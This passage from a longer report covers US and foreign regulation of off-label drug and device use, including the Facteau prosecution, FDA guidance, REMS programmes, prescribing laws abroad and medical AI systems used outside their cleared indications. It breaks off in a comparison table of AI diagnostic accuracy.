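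In July 2008, two surgeons demonstrated the device by live video at a conference that Acclarent sponsored. One showed that saline poured out at once and explained that the pores suited Kenalog instead. The surgeons made the final decision to go ahead with the demonstration, but Facteau had directed that it be put on the programme.

At a national meeting of ear, nose and throat surgeons that September, Acclarent divided its booth into an American side and an international side. Representatives on the American side avoided discussing unapproved uses and did not demonstrate the saline use. When surgeons asked what Stratus was for, these representatives sent them to the international side, where other staff told them about Kenalog.

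In a month-long training course, new sales representatives learned about the steroid but not about any clinical benefit of using Stratus with saline. Trainers taught them to ask surgeons "probing" questions that would lead the surgeons to bring up steroids themselves. The FDA treats answers to unsolicited questions more leniently than sales pitches, and Facteau later argued that the training kept representatives within that policy.

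Surgeons who bought the device also received training. They usually practised by filling the balloon with Kenalog or with coffee creamer, which looks like Kenalog. Acclarent's trainers mentioned that the device was cleared for saline, but their slides did not explain how to use it with saline. In March 2010 Acclarent told the FDA that surgeons were using Stratus mainly off-label. One surgeon who advised the company testified that he used saline in about 15% of his procedures with the device. The sales representatives who testified knew of no surgeon who used saline. Stratus brought in $33.5 million between 2008 and 2011.

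Prosecutors charged Facteau and the head of sales, Patrick Fabian, in 2015. After a thirty-day trial in 2016, the jury acquitted them of conspiracy and wire fraud and found that they had not intended to defraud or mislead. It convicted them on ten misdemeanor counts of distributing an adulterated or misbranded device. The jury rejected the claims that the labeling was false and that the directions for use were inadequate. The misbranding convictions were based on Acclarent's failure to notify the FDA again before selling Stratus for a new use.

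### Can speech be evidence without being the crime?

The trial judge told the jurors that they could not convict the executives "based solely on truthful, non-misleading statements" about an off-label use, but that they could consider such statements, along with the other evidence, in deciding what use the company intended. Facteau argued on appeal that the jurors should have ignored truthful promotion, because using it as evidence indirectly punished him for it.

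The First Circuit rejected this argument in December 2023. It relied on *Wisconsin v. Mitchell*, a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use an attacker's words to show that he had chosen his victim by race. It also distinguished *Caronia*, because the evidence against Facteau and Fabian included the size of the pores, the regulatory strategy and the company's internal messages as well as what its staff told surgeons. Both men also made business decisions, whereas Caronia's whole job was to promote the drug.

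Fabian also argued that the jury should have considered only promotional statements to potential customers, not internal documents. The court rejected this too, because a company's conduct and private messages can reveal its intentions. If both arguments had succeeded, the jury could have considered neither truthful promotion nor the company's internal plans. A manufacturer could then have designed a device for an unapproved use and told doctors about it truthfully, with almost no risk of conviction.

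The comparison with *Mitchell* is imperfect. The beating in that case was a crime whatever the attacker said, and his words only increased the sentence. Shipping Stratus was lawful when the company intended it as a saline spacer but a crime when the company intended it for Kenalog, so the company's statements could help turn a lawful sale into an unlawful one.

But many crimes depend on intent in this way. Someone may lawfully carry a crowbar down the street, but not on the way to a burglary, and a remark to a friend could prove where they were going. In *Whitaker v. Thompson*, which the First Circuit cited, another federal appeals court accepted the same reasoning and held that the government may use a seller's claims to establish intended use even if those claims make an otherwise lawful sale illegal.

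One way to test the distinction is to ask what evidence would remain without the truthful statements. The evidence against Acclarent would still include a balloon that didn't work with saline, a plan to sell it for use with a steroid, and an FDA letter requiring a new application. Very little would remain against Caronia. The distinction therefore makes sense when a company has organised its business around an unapproved use, but is much less convincing when a representative has only made a true remark to a doctor.

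It probably also makes drug cases harder to prove than device cases. A balloon's pores can show which liquid its designers intended, but a gabapentin capsule is the same whether the patient has epilepsy or back pain. Prosecutors in a drug case would need other evidence, such as the payments to doctors and false claims in the Neurontin case. A company that made only truthful claims and kept few records of its plans would be hard to convict.

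The distinction between speech as a crime and speech as evidence of one does not leave companies free to speak. If a lawyer warns a company that a sentence could help convict its executives, the company may well keep quiet in either case. The First Circuit acknowledged that sellers would choose their words carefully as a result, but considered this an incidental effect of a law aimed at the sale of unapproved products, and therefore constitutional.

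The executives also complained that "intended use" was too vague a basis for a criminal charge if almost anything could be evidence of it. The court replied that businesses can get legal advice, so the law does not have to be as precise for them as for ordinary people. It said the rule was not vague merely because it was unclear how much evidence would be enough in a close case, and it did not consider this case close.

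In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, so *Caronia* and *Facteau* both stand, each binding only the federal courts in its own region. They are compatible, since even the *Caronia* majority accepted that speech can be evidence of intended use. But the First Circuit did not have to decide whether the Constitution allows a conviction for truthful promotion alone, because the trial judge had told the jury not to convict on that basis.

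Tyler expects the convictions to deter other companies, partly because the defendants probably spent millions on lawyers. The convictions may also worry executives more than a company fine would, since Facteau and Fabian were personally liable. But they were far from certain. In an earlier Texas case against the device company Vascular Solutions, the judge also rejected a free-speech objection, and the jury then acquitted the company and its chief executive of all charges. Facteau and Fabian's appeal ended fifteen years after Stratus went on sale.

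### What the FDA's 2025 guidance allows

The FDA's guidance of January 2025, which the agency has not yet put into effect, is the latest of these safe harbours. It describes what a manufacturer may send to doctors on its own initiative about an unapproved use. The guidance is not binding, and a company that follows it doesn't have to submit the material to the FDA when first sending it out.

The guidance covers communications with doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other professionals who prescribe or administer products to individual patients. It gives companies no assurance about advertising to the public. Separate guidance from 2018 covers communications with insurers and others who decide which treatments to pay for.

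A company may share complete articles from peer-reviewed journals, as well as treatment guidelines, textbooks and material from online medical references. The publisher of an article must be independent, with an expert editorial board and a public policy on conflicts of interest. The company may add its own presentation, such as slides or a video, if it also supplies the original publication and identifies the parts it wrote.

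The underlying research must be scientifically sound, but it does not have to meet the standard for approval. The FDA considers randomised, double-blind trials the most reliable for drugs, but it also allows studies without a control group and studies that observe patients in ordinary care. For devices, it allows well-documented case histories and some laboratory or animal research. A company can therefore tell doctors about a use before it has enough evidence to put that use on the label.

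With this material, the FDA recommends that the company disclose:

- that the FDA has not approved the use, and that its safety and effectiveness have not been established
- the approved uses, with a copy of the current label or a way to get one
- the label's contraindications, and any warnings or limits that concern the unapproved use
- serious or fatal risks relevant to the use, including any the company knows about that are not on the label
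- any author or editor who worked for the company or received money from it
- the study's important methods, results and limitations, if the publication leaves them out
- other sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions.

The disclosures are shorter if the company sends a whole textbook or treatment guideline that isn't mainly about its own products.

The FDA also wants companies to keep this material apart from ordinary advertising, so that doctors don't mistake an unapproved use for an approved one. It recommends separate areas within a conference booth and separate web pages, with no direct links from the advertising to the off-label material. A representative may deliver both kinds of material on one visit, but should not mix them. The agency cites *Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* to support this approach, reasoning that courts can give the same speech different levels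 of protection depending on how a company communicates it.

Companies lose the guidance's protection if they use anything other than the science to persuade doctors in their own presentations. The FDA's examples are celebrity endorsements, jingles, gifts, slogans, and emotional appeals such as a picture of a sunrise or a basket of puppies. A company may write "Click here to access the full article for free!" but not "Click here to start improving your patients' lives today."

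The agency gives two reasons for this limit. Efforts to persuade are particularly clear evidence that a company wants doctors to adopt the use, and companies would have less reason to run the trials needed for approval if they could advertise unapproved uses in the same way as approved ones. The limit is a reasonable compromise in principle, but a well-chosen article can persuade a doctor just as a slogan can. A company could repeatedly send out the sound study most favourable to its product and stay within the guidance, as long as it disclosed the conflicting studies.

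The guidance bars companies from sharing conclusions that later research has refuted. The FDA's example is the belief about irregular heartbeats that the CAST trial disproved. The rule protects patients only after someone has run the decisive trial. Before 1989, the rule might well have allowed a company to send doctors sound studies showing that the drugs suppressed irregular beats.

The FDA would also find it hard to check whether companies comply. The disclosures about paid authors and unfavourable studies address tactics that whistleblowers described in earlier cases. But the agency may never see the material, and can't hear what a representative says while handing it over.

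### Vanda's lawsuit in Texas

Facteau also argued that the FDA's safe harbours discriminate by protecting some truthful speech and leaving the rest available as evidence. The First Circuit replied that the safe harbours give companies more protection than the Constitution requires. However, his lawyers had not raised the point properly at trial, so the court looked only for an obvious error. A company could still bring a fuller challenge, as Vanda Pharmaceuticals did in April 2025.

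Vanda sells Hetlioz for two rare sleep problems and also sought approval for jet lag, which the FDA first refused in 2019. Vanda sued the agency in the Southern District of Texas together with a doctor and a frequent flier, as Fierce Pharma's *After Hetlioz's rejection in jet lag disorder, Vanda sues FDA* reported. It asked the court to declare that it had a constitutional right to give doctors and patients truthful information about Hetlioz for jet lag, and to stop the FDA from penalising it for doing so. The 2025 guidance would not have covered the messages to patients. Because its co-plaintiffs wanted the information, Vanda could argue that the rules harmed listeners as well as the company.

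Vanda also objected to the recommended statement that the drug's safety and effectiveness for the unapproved use "has not been established". According to the law firm Steptoe's commentary, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Inc. v. FDA*, the company believed its trials had established both. It argued that the FDA was forcing it to express an opinion it did not hold, on a question open to good-faith debate.

This objection has some force. American courts readily allow the government to require factual disclosures from advertisers, and a statement that the FDA has not approved a use is factual, but scientists sometimes disagree about whether a drug works. However, the guidance is voluntary, so the FDA could reply that Vanda was free to word its own message, though the company would then lose the agency's assurance. The FDA might also avoid the problem by asking companies to state that the agency itself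 has not found the use safe and effective.

No court ruled on these arguments. In July 2025 the FDA asked to suspend the deadlines in the case because it planned to seek dismissal or a transfer to another court. In August Vanda won a separate case in Washington, where an appeals court set aside the agency's refusal to hold a hearing on the jet lag application. The court called the FDA's treatment of the company's trial evidence "cursory", according to Fierce Pharma's *Vanda and the FDA make nice, agreeing to squash several disputes*.

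The FDA then agreed to review the application again by 7 January 2026, and in return Vanda Pharmaceuticals agreed to drop two lawsuits and pause others. Vanda told investors that it had dismissed the Texas free-speech case in October 2025 under this agreement.

In January 2026 the FDA again decided that it could not approve Hetlioz for jet lag based on Vanda Pharmaceuticals' application as it stood. Vanda asked for a hearing, which the FDA commissioner's office granted in March. The matter was still pending when Vanda reported its first-quarter 2026 results.

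## 1998 to 2026: limits on supply, payment and prescribers

Whatever a seller says about a drug, regulators can restrict who supplies it, insurers can refuse to pay for it, and legislatures can set conditions for prescribing it. These controls on off-label use have worked best when someone had to check a fact about the patient, such as a negative pregnancy test result, each time the drug was supplied, and poorly when doctors only had to confirm that they understood the rules.

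### Fentanyl for cancer pain

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that manufacturers must run for a drug with serious risks. A few of these programmes only give out information. The others may require doctors and pharmacists to be certified, patients to join a registry, or a laboratory test before each supply. In May 2023, 63 drugs or groups of drugs had a REMS, and 59 of those programmes included such restrictions, according to *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs*.

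The FDA used a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) to enforce the label of a group of lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver fentanyl quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. It had approved them only for opioid-tolerant cancer patients with *breakthrough pain*, which is sudden pain that regular medicine does not control. Patients count as opioid-tolerant after taking at least 60 milligrams of morphine a day by mouth, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer. In patients who are not opioid-tolerant, any dose could dangerously slow breathing.

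Prosecutors had already tried to stop companies from promoting these products for other uses. In 2008 Cephalon, the maker of the fentanyl lozenge Actiq, entered a criminal plea over allegations that it had promoted the drug for migraine and other non-cancer pain, and for patients who were not opioid-tolerant. The consumer newsletter article *Risky Fentanyl 'Candy' Drugs Finally Discontinued in the United States* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2025) recounts the case.

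The REMS began in March 2012. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training and enrol before they could prescribe or dispense the products. Each patient signed an agreement with the doctor, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly and sent the FDA regular reports.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the strategy's first five years, using 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained under freedom of information law. In the manufacturers' surveys, 87% of prescribers knew after one year that the products were contraindicated in patients without opioid tolerance, and 92% knew after five. These surveys may overstate what doctors knew, because only about 6% of the prescribers contacted took part.

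Insurance claims showed that many doctors did not follow the rule. In the manufacturers' four-year report, 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not filled enough opioid prescriptions to count as tolerant when they received fentanyl. A year later, the share ranged from 34.6% to 55.4% depending on the product. Certification limited who could prescribe fentanyl, as vetted access limits who can use some AI models, but it did not limit what doctors prescribed it for.

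The manufacturers' plan for doctors who broke the rules set penalties from a warning to removal from the programme, and it listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation. But the manufacturers looked for violations mainly in the programme's own records and in reports to its call centre. They reported no such prescriptions and no doctors removed for inappropriate prescribing, although their own analysis of insurance claims had found thousands of patients without tolerance. They earned money from every prescription, so they had little reason to look harder.

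The FDA itself had weakened one of the main safeguards. At first doctors had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the programme restricted clinical judgment, the agency replaced this with a statement that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement and still prescribe fentanyl to a patient who did not meet the definition. The FDA did not ask for an analysis of insurance claims until August 2015. In December 2017 it concluded that the programme was "not meeting its overall goal or most of the objectives".

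Better training might not have solved the problem, because some doctors disagreed with the label. After four years, 34% of surveyed prescribers said they gave the products to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer, a use that was off-label but not contraindicated. About a third of these doctors said they did so because the drug was effective, a third because it worked quickly, and 28% because other medicines had failed. Others were mistaken about the label, and in the next survey 18% of prescribers thought the FDA had approved this use.

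### What changed after enrolment began

Rollman and his colleagues had no claims data from before the programme. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) included that earlier period in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, which covers 99,601 fentanyl prescriptions that Medicare patients filled between 2010 and 2014. Prescribing dropped by 26.7% when the programme began. It started to rise again about a year later and returned almost to its old level, even though fewer doctors were prescribing the products.

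The recovery coincided with the growth of Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Its manufacturer reportedly used aggressive sales tactics and guided doctors and patients through the programme's requirements, which would have made enrolment part of its sales process.

The programme did have a lasting effect on the most dangerous prescribing. Before it began, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth when the programme started, and then by about 2% a month. The much worse figures in the manufacturers' reports are compatible with this result because the two analyses defined tolerance differently. Fleischman and his colleagues counted patients as tolerant if their average opioid dose was high enough over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The manufacturers required seven continuous days of sufficient opioids immediately before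 the fentanyl prescription.

The programme showed little sign of a similar effect on use outside cancer. Over the five years, 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis in the same calendar year, and in the main analysis that share did not change significantly when the programme began. Under a broader definition of cancer, the share fell by 7%, but the fall later reversed. In the main analysis, prescriptions dropped by 27% both for patients with cancer and for those without, so some cancer patients may have lost a useful painkiller. Approved and unapproved uses of gabapentin had similarly fallen together after the Neurontin settlement.

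Warnings without restrictions have done no better. In 2018 the Spanish medicines agency reminded doctors that transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl was only for cancer pain in patients already taking regular opioids. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl* reports that a safety letter and two reviews of patients' medicines in the Valencia region reduced inappropriate prescriptions only modestly and temporarily.

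### The redesign and the end of production

The FDA approved a stricter programme in December 2020, and it took effect the following March. Under the original programme, doctors mainly had to learn a rule about opioid tolerance, but now they and the pharmacist had to apply it to each patient. FDA's *Questions and Answers* on the programme explains that doctors must document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription. Before dispensing the drug, the pharmacist must check that the doctor has done this and that the patient's tolerance has not changed, for example by consulting a state prescription database. Patients must also join a registry, which the agency uses to monitor misuse and overdoses.

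The products have since almost disappeared. In August 2024 the manufacturers announced that they would end production the next month, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The programme stopped accepting new patients, doctors and pharmacies, but it will formally remain in place as long as the products are approved.

Worst Pills, Best Pills attributes the withdrawal, which the FDA did not request, to falling sales. Sales of Actiq alone had exceeded $590 million in 2006. The stricter checks may have contributed to the decline, but so may lawsuits and public alarm about opioids. The small number of remaining patients is therefore weak evidence that the redesign worked.

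### Thalidomide

Thalidomide caused the birth defects that led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962. It went on sale in the United States in 1998, after the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy on condition that the manufacturer restrict its distribution. Every prescriber, pharmacist and patient had to register. Sexually active women who could become pregnant had to use two methods of birth control and have a negative pregnancy test within 24 hours before starting treatment, then further tests during it.

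The programme did not try to limit the diseases for which doctors prescribed thalidomide. According to *Thalidomide use in the US*, more than 88% of the drug's use between July 2001 and the end of 2004 was for cancer, although the FDA did not approve it for any cancer until 2006. By the end of 2004 about 124,000 patients had registered, including about 6,000 women who could become pregnant. Only three of these women had confirmed pregnancies. One tested negative before treatment and positive during it, and later miscarried. The other two had been pregnant before they received the drug.

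So nearly all the use was off-label, yet the harm that the programme was meant to prevent was very rare, partly because only one patient in twenty could become pregnant. The programme may also have missed some pregnancies, and doctors may not always have followed the testing rules. Later insurance records show both required tests before treatment for only 12% of the women at risk who started thalidomide or one of two related drugs. The true figure is probably higher, because the records omit tests that nobody billed to the insurer.

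### Isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, a treatment for severe acne that also causes birth defects, is a harder case because many of its users are young women. Its programme, iPLEDGE, is the largest REMS, with more than 300,000 new patients a year. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023), a briefing for the agency's advisers, describes how it worked at the time for a patient who could become pregnant:

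1. She enrolled and took two pregnancy tests at least 19 days apart.
2. The doctor recorded the results, her contraception and the fact that he or she had counselled her.
3. She confirmed her contraception and answered questions about the risks.
4. The pharmacist asked the central system for an authorisation number, which it issued only if all these steps were complete.
5. She collected the drug within seven days of the second test, and repeated the monthly steps before each further supply.

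The rules are hard to ignore because pharmacists must request authorisation before dispensing isotretinoin. Between 2017 and 2021, the programme confirmed only 0.6 to 2 cases of unauthorised dispensing for every 10,000 authorised prescriptions. In each reporting period, pregnancy tests detected 20 to 48 pregnancies before treatment began.

Some women still become pregnant while taking the drug. The central system can confirm that a patient has named two contraceptives, but not that she uses them. The most common reasons doctors gave for these pregnancies were that the woman had not used two contraceptives, had not managed to abstain from sex, or had used a contraceptive that failed.

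Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. The first row of the table comes from the FDA's briefing, and the other rows come from *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a German study that also reviewed research from elsewhere.

| Country and period | Evidence | Pregnancies per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2017–2021 | Pregnancies reported to iPLEDGE | 0.6–0.9 |
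| United States, 1997–2017 | Reports to the FDA's side-effect database | 3.3–6.5 |
| Canada, 1996–2011 | Administrative health data from four provinces | 3.1–6.2 |
| Germany | The study's own population data | 3.5–6.7 |
| France, 1987–2011 | Several population studies combined | 0.32–0.95 |

The iPLEDGE figure probably leaves out some pregnancies, because it counts only those that someone reported. The other American figure includes years before iPLEDGE existed. The manufacturers compared their results with the general American rate of 45 unintended pregnancies a year per 1,000 women and girls aged 15 to 44. But *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* (2023), a briefing by their group, IPMG, acknowledges that the two rates are not directly comparable.

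It is also unclear whether iPLEDGE improved on SMART, the less strict programme it replaced. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a California study of 9,912 courses of treatment and 29 exposed pregnancies that found a significantly lower risk under iPLEDGE. But *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* cites comparative data that suggest no significant reduction. The evidence that pharmacists follow iPLEDGE is therefore much stronger than the evidence that its extra requirements prevent pregnancies.

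The programme is also very inconvenient. In the year to February 2021, the central system authorised about 2.0 million prescriptions and refused 3.3 million requests, though it could refuse the same prescription several times before the paperwork was complete. Between 15% and 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the first seven-day window and had to wait 19 days before taking another test. Those waits led to the detection of 12 pregnancies over the five reporting periods.

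The FDA approved looser rules for isotretinoin on 9 February 2026, to take effect 180 days later, in early August, according to FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page. The new rules let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, but tests before treatment must still take place in a medical setting. A patient who misses the window for collecting a prescription can repeat the test at once. Doctors no longer have to record monthly counselling for patients who cannot become pregnant, according to a pharmacists' association notice, NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026). In 2023 the FDA's reviewers had advised against home testing because some patients had falsified their results.

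### Controlling a hazard or controlling a use

The label for isotretinoin covers only severe acne with large nodules that other treatments have failed to clear. The authorisation number does not depend on severity, however, so a doctor can complete every step for a patient with milder acne. Like the thalidomide programme, iPLEDGE is designed to prevent one kind of harm and lets the doctor decide which disease to treat with the drug.

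This approach seems to work better than enforcing an indication. Some of the best evidence comes from the fentanyl programme, which tried both. Its rule on opioid tolerance addressed the risk that a patient would stop breathing, while its rule on cancer addressed what the drug was used for. Fleischman and his colleagues found a lasting improvement on opioid tolerance but almost none on cancer, although the same doctors had completed the same training.

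One likely reason is that doctors agree about the hazard. Hardly any doctor wants a patient to take thalidomide while pregnant, but many thought fentanyl was a reasonable treatment for severe pain unrelated to cancer. A hazard may also be easier to check than a diagnosis. A pregnancy test gives a fairly clear answer within minutes, whereas a pharmacist must usually trust the doctor's diagnosis.

But focusing on a hazard is not enough by itself. Under the original fentanyl programme, many patients without opioid tolerance still received the drug because nobody had to prove tolerance before each supply. Regulators must also know the hazard in advance. Testing every thalidomide user for pregnancy would not have revealed that an accepted off-label use raised the risk of a heart attack. *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs* found that only 11 of 62 REMS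 programmes aimed to prevent harm to a fetus, so most concern hazards that may have no test as simple as a pregnancy test.

### Refusing to pay

An insurer can treat two uses of the same pill differently, which is hard for the FDA. Under a 1990 law, state Medicaid programmes must generally cover a drug for any use that the FDA has approved or that certain drug compendia support, but they may exclude other uses. Medicare's prescription drug plans, which began in 2006, use a similar definition of which uses can be covered.

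The compendia therefore act as a second, less formal approval system. They can list a good use at no cost to the manufacturer, but they can also be wrong, as with the anaemia drugs. Medicare's drug plans accept evidence from medical journals only for cancer, so if no compendium lists a use, they may refuse to cover the drug for a patient with a rare disease even when it did well in a published trial.

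An insurer can limit payment to certain uses of a drug only if it knows why the patient is taking it. Medicare helped pay for every fentanyl prescription in Fleischman and his colleagues' study, yet most went to people without a recent cancer diagnosis. Medicare's rules should have excluded those prescriptions unless a compendium supported the use. But an ordinary pharmacy claim, like a prescription, often doesn't include the diagnosis.

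Under *prior authorisation*, the insurer asks for the diagnosis or other evidence before it agrees to pay. This requirement seems to have reduced gabapentin prescriptions in the Florida study that Kesselheim and his colleagues cited, probably because it affected each new claim, which an end to promotion did not.

Doctors and patients can get around prior authorisation, however. Whistleblowers accused drug companies of teaching doctors' offices to falsify billing codes, and a patient can pay cash for a cheap generic. Prior authorisation is therefore likely to have most effect on expensive drugs, which insurers have the most reason to restrict whether or not the off-label use is dangerous. It can also delay treatment a patient needs. Federal law limits the delay in Medicaid by requiring a reply within 24 hours and, in an emergency, at least a 72-hour supply of most covered drugs.

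### China's conditions for prescribers

China regulates the prescribing decision itself. Its Physician Law, which the legislature passed in August 2021, allows off-label prescribing under four conditions:

- there is no effective or better treatment
- evidence-based medicine supports the use
- the patient gives informed consent
- the hospital reviews and approves the use.

If American doctors had to meet the second condition, most of the off-label prescriptions that Radley and colleagues counted would probably be unlawful. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* (Liang and Cai, 2025) uses court judgments and 28 surveys to examine how well Chinese hospitals comply.

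The most encouraging figures come from the obstetrics department of a hospital in Lianyungang, on China's east coast. Reviewers there compared off-label prescriptions from the first halves of 2021 and 2022. The share without sufficient evidence fell from 8.3% to 2.5% for outpatients and from 30.0% to 9.0% for inpatients.

These are large improvements, but they come from one department with no comparison group. The law took effect in March 2022, so it was not in force for two months of the second period. The department may have been preparing for the law, or may already have been improving. Results elsewhere were much worse. After the law passed, 62% of off-label use in an obstetrics and gynaecology department in Bengbu lacked sufficient evidence, as did 19% in a dermatology clinic.

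Many hospitals had not set up the required procedures. In a survey of 415 hospitals in Guizhou province, 48% had an internal review process for off-label use and 63% required patients' consent. Among the province's larger hospitals, 84% had a review process and 75% required consent. A small hospital could find the review condition particularly hard to meet because it may not have the specialists to judge the evidence for an unusual prescription.

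Courts enforce the conditions mainly after a patient sues. Liang and Cai found 46 relevant judgments from 2014 to 2024, 41 of which held the hospital liable. Hospitals lost 35 of the 40 cases decided before the law passed and all five that both arose and were decided afterward, so the new rules made little visible difference to the outcome. Disputes that reach judgment are a poor guide to ordinary prescribing.

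The courts most often faulted hospitals for lacking evidence or failing to obtain consent. They did not consider in any of the judgments whether a better treatment was available, and none of the hospital surveys measured this. That condition may be the hardest to apply, because it requires comparing the treatment with every alternative for a particular patient.

### France after Mediator

France tightened its rules after a scandal over Mediator, which the French company Servier sold from 1976 to 2009. The drug was for overweight people with diabetes, but doctors also widely prescribed it off-label for weight loss. The body converts both Mediator and fenfluramine, one half of the fen-phen combination, into the same substance, and both drugs damage heart valves. Estimates of Mediator's death toll in France range from about 500 to 2,000. In 2021 a Paris court convicted Servier of aggravated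 deception and manslaughter.

Stricter control of off-label prescribing would have prevented only some of these deaths. Mediator was also dangerous for the diabetic patients it was approved to treat, and French regulators left it on sale for twelve years after fenfluramine was withdrawn.

Under a law of December 2011, French doctors could prescribe off-label only if no suitable approved alternative existed and either the regulator had issued a temporary recommendation for the use or the doctor considered the drug indispensable in light of the scientific evidence. Doctors also had to tell the patient that the prescription was off-label and mark it as such. American prescriptions usually carry no such mark.

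The recommendations gave the regulator a way to respond when doctors adopted a new use, somewhat like the duty the FDA proposed for itself in 1972 and later dropped. In 2014 the French agency issued one for baclofen, a muscle relaxant that doctors were prescribing for alcohol dependence. The agency set conditions for the treatment and arranged for patient data to be collected. In 2018 it approved a baclofen product for that use. France replaced these recommendations in 2021 with a similar system for "compassionate" prescribing. But doctors can still prescribe without a recommendation if they judge the drug indispensable, so the strength of the French rules depends heavily on whether anyone reviews that judgment.

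### Banning one use of a device

The FDA has also tried to prohibit a single use of a product. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, a residential school in Massachusetts for people with developmental and behavioural disabilities, gave some residents electric shocks through the skin to stop them from injuring themselves or attacking others. In March 2020 the FDA banned shock devices for these purposes because it considered the risks of injury and psychological harm unreasonable. It did not ban similar devices for other purposes, such as helping people stop smoking.

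The school and some residents' families sued. In *Judge Rotenberg Center v. FDA* (2021), a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the ban by two votes to one. The law at the time allowed the FDA to ban a device, but the majority held that the agency could not ban it for one use and leave it on sale for others. Such a ban would restrict how doctors used a lawful device, which the 1997 clause protecting the practice of medicine did not allow.

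After the ruling, if a device was dangerous in one use and helpful in another, the FDA had to either ban it for everyone or allow practitioners to use it for both. A ban would deprive some patients of a useful treatment, and allowing both uses would leave others at risk.

Congress changed the law in a December 2022 spending bill. The FDA may now ban a device for specific intended uses, and a device banned for a use no longer counts as lawfully marketed for that use. The clause on the practice of medicine therefore doesn't protect a practitioner who uses the device that way. In March 2024 the FDA used this power to propose a new ban on using the shock devices to treat self-injury and aggression.

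This power is the closest Congress has come to letting the FDA prohibit an off-label use directly, but it covers only devices, not drugs. The agency must show either substantial deception or an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury. A lack of evidence that the use works is not enough. Before the shock devices, the only devices the FDA had banned were powdered medical gloves and artificial hair fibres for implanting in the scalp.

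## 2018 to 2026: medical AI approved for one purpose

American law treats most medical AI systems as devices, so doctors may use a cleared system on patients or for tasks outside its label. Tests on children suggest that systems built for adults still find most disease but can raise many more false alarms. It is much less clear how often doctors use AI this way in ordinary care. A further problem is that people can ask chatbots for medical advice that no regulator has approved them to give.

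### How an AI device's use is defined

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, checks people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A camera operator photographs the eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor's review. According to Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, the manufacturer's statement of what the system is for:

- the system detects only diabetic retinopathy that is more than mild
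- patients must be at least 22 and have diabetes, but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy
- the users must be health care providers
- the photographs must come from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400.

The statement also excludes pregnant patients and anyone with symptoms such as blurred vision. The FDA's *Indications for Use* form for EyeArt, a similar system, also limits it to adults but names three cameras. A clinic that photographs an eligible patient with any other camera is therefore using the system off-label.

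These limits largely follow the evidence. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* tested IDx-DR on 900 people aged 22 to 84 at primary care clinics. The system correctly flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without it (its *specificity*). The FDA authorised it in 2018 based on these results.

### An adult eye test used on children

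A doctor who uses LumineticsCore on a 12-year-old is using it off-label. The 1997 clause on the practice of medicine allows this, but Digital Diagnostics may not market the system for children without the FDA's permission.

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report that in their earlier research on young people, the system had a sensitivity of 85.7%, close to the adult figure, but a specificity of only 79.3%.

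That loss of specificity matters because few young people have the disease. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 young patients have it, a rate within the range that Wolf and colleagues give for children with diabetes. The system would find 60 of them and miss 10. It would wrongly flag about 193 of the 930 patients without the disease, compared with about 86 if it were as specific as in adults. Only about a quarter of the patients it sent to an eye doctor would have the disease.

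The off-label use may still be worthwhile, because many young people with diabetes never get the eye examinations they need. Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either an AI eye examination during a diabetes clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor, with some education about why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group within six months.

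The system flagged 25 of the 81. Based on a retina specialist's review, its specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. Sixteen of the 25 later saw an eye doctor. In the referral group, none of the 18 patients who saw an eye doctor had the disease.

The comparison favoured the AI because its patients did not have to make a second appointment. The trial also did not measure whether patients' sight improved, and one of the researchers was affiliated with the manufacturer. But a false alarm leads mainly to an unnecessary eye appointment, while a missed case can lead to blindness. The off-label test is probably better than none for a child who would otherwise go unexamined.

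### Chest X-rays of younger and older children

Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a program that reads chest X-rays, has European clearance for patients aged 14 and over. Its developers trained it on 262,445 X-rays of adults. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 958 X-rays of children aged 2 to 14 from a German hospital and compared its findings with those of radiologists.

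| System and patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore, adults | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| LumineticsCore, young people | 85.7% | 79.3% |
| Lunit, ages 7 to 14 | 86.2% | 90.3% |
| Lunit, ages 2 to 6 | 88.1% | 74.0% |

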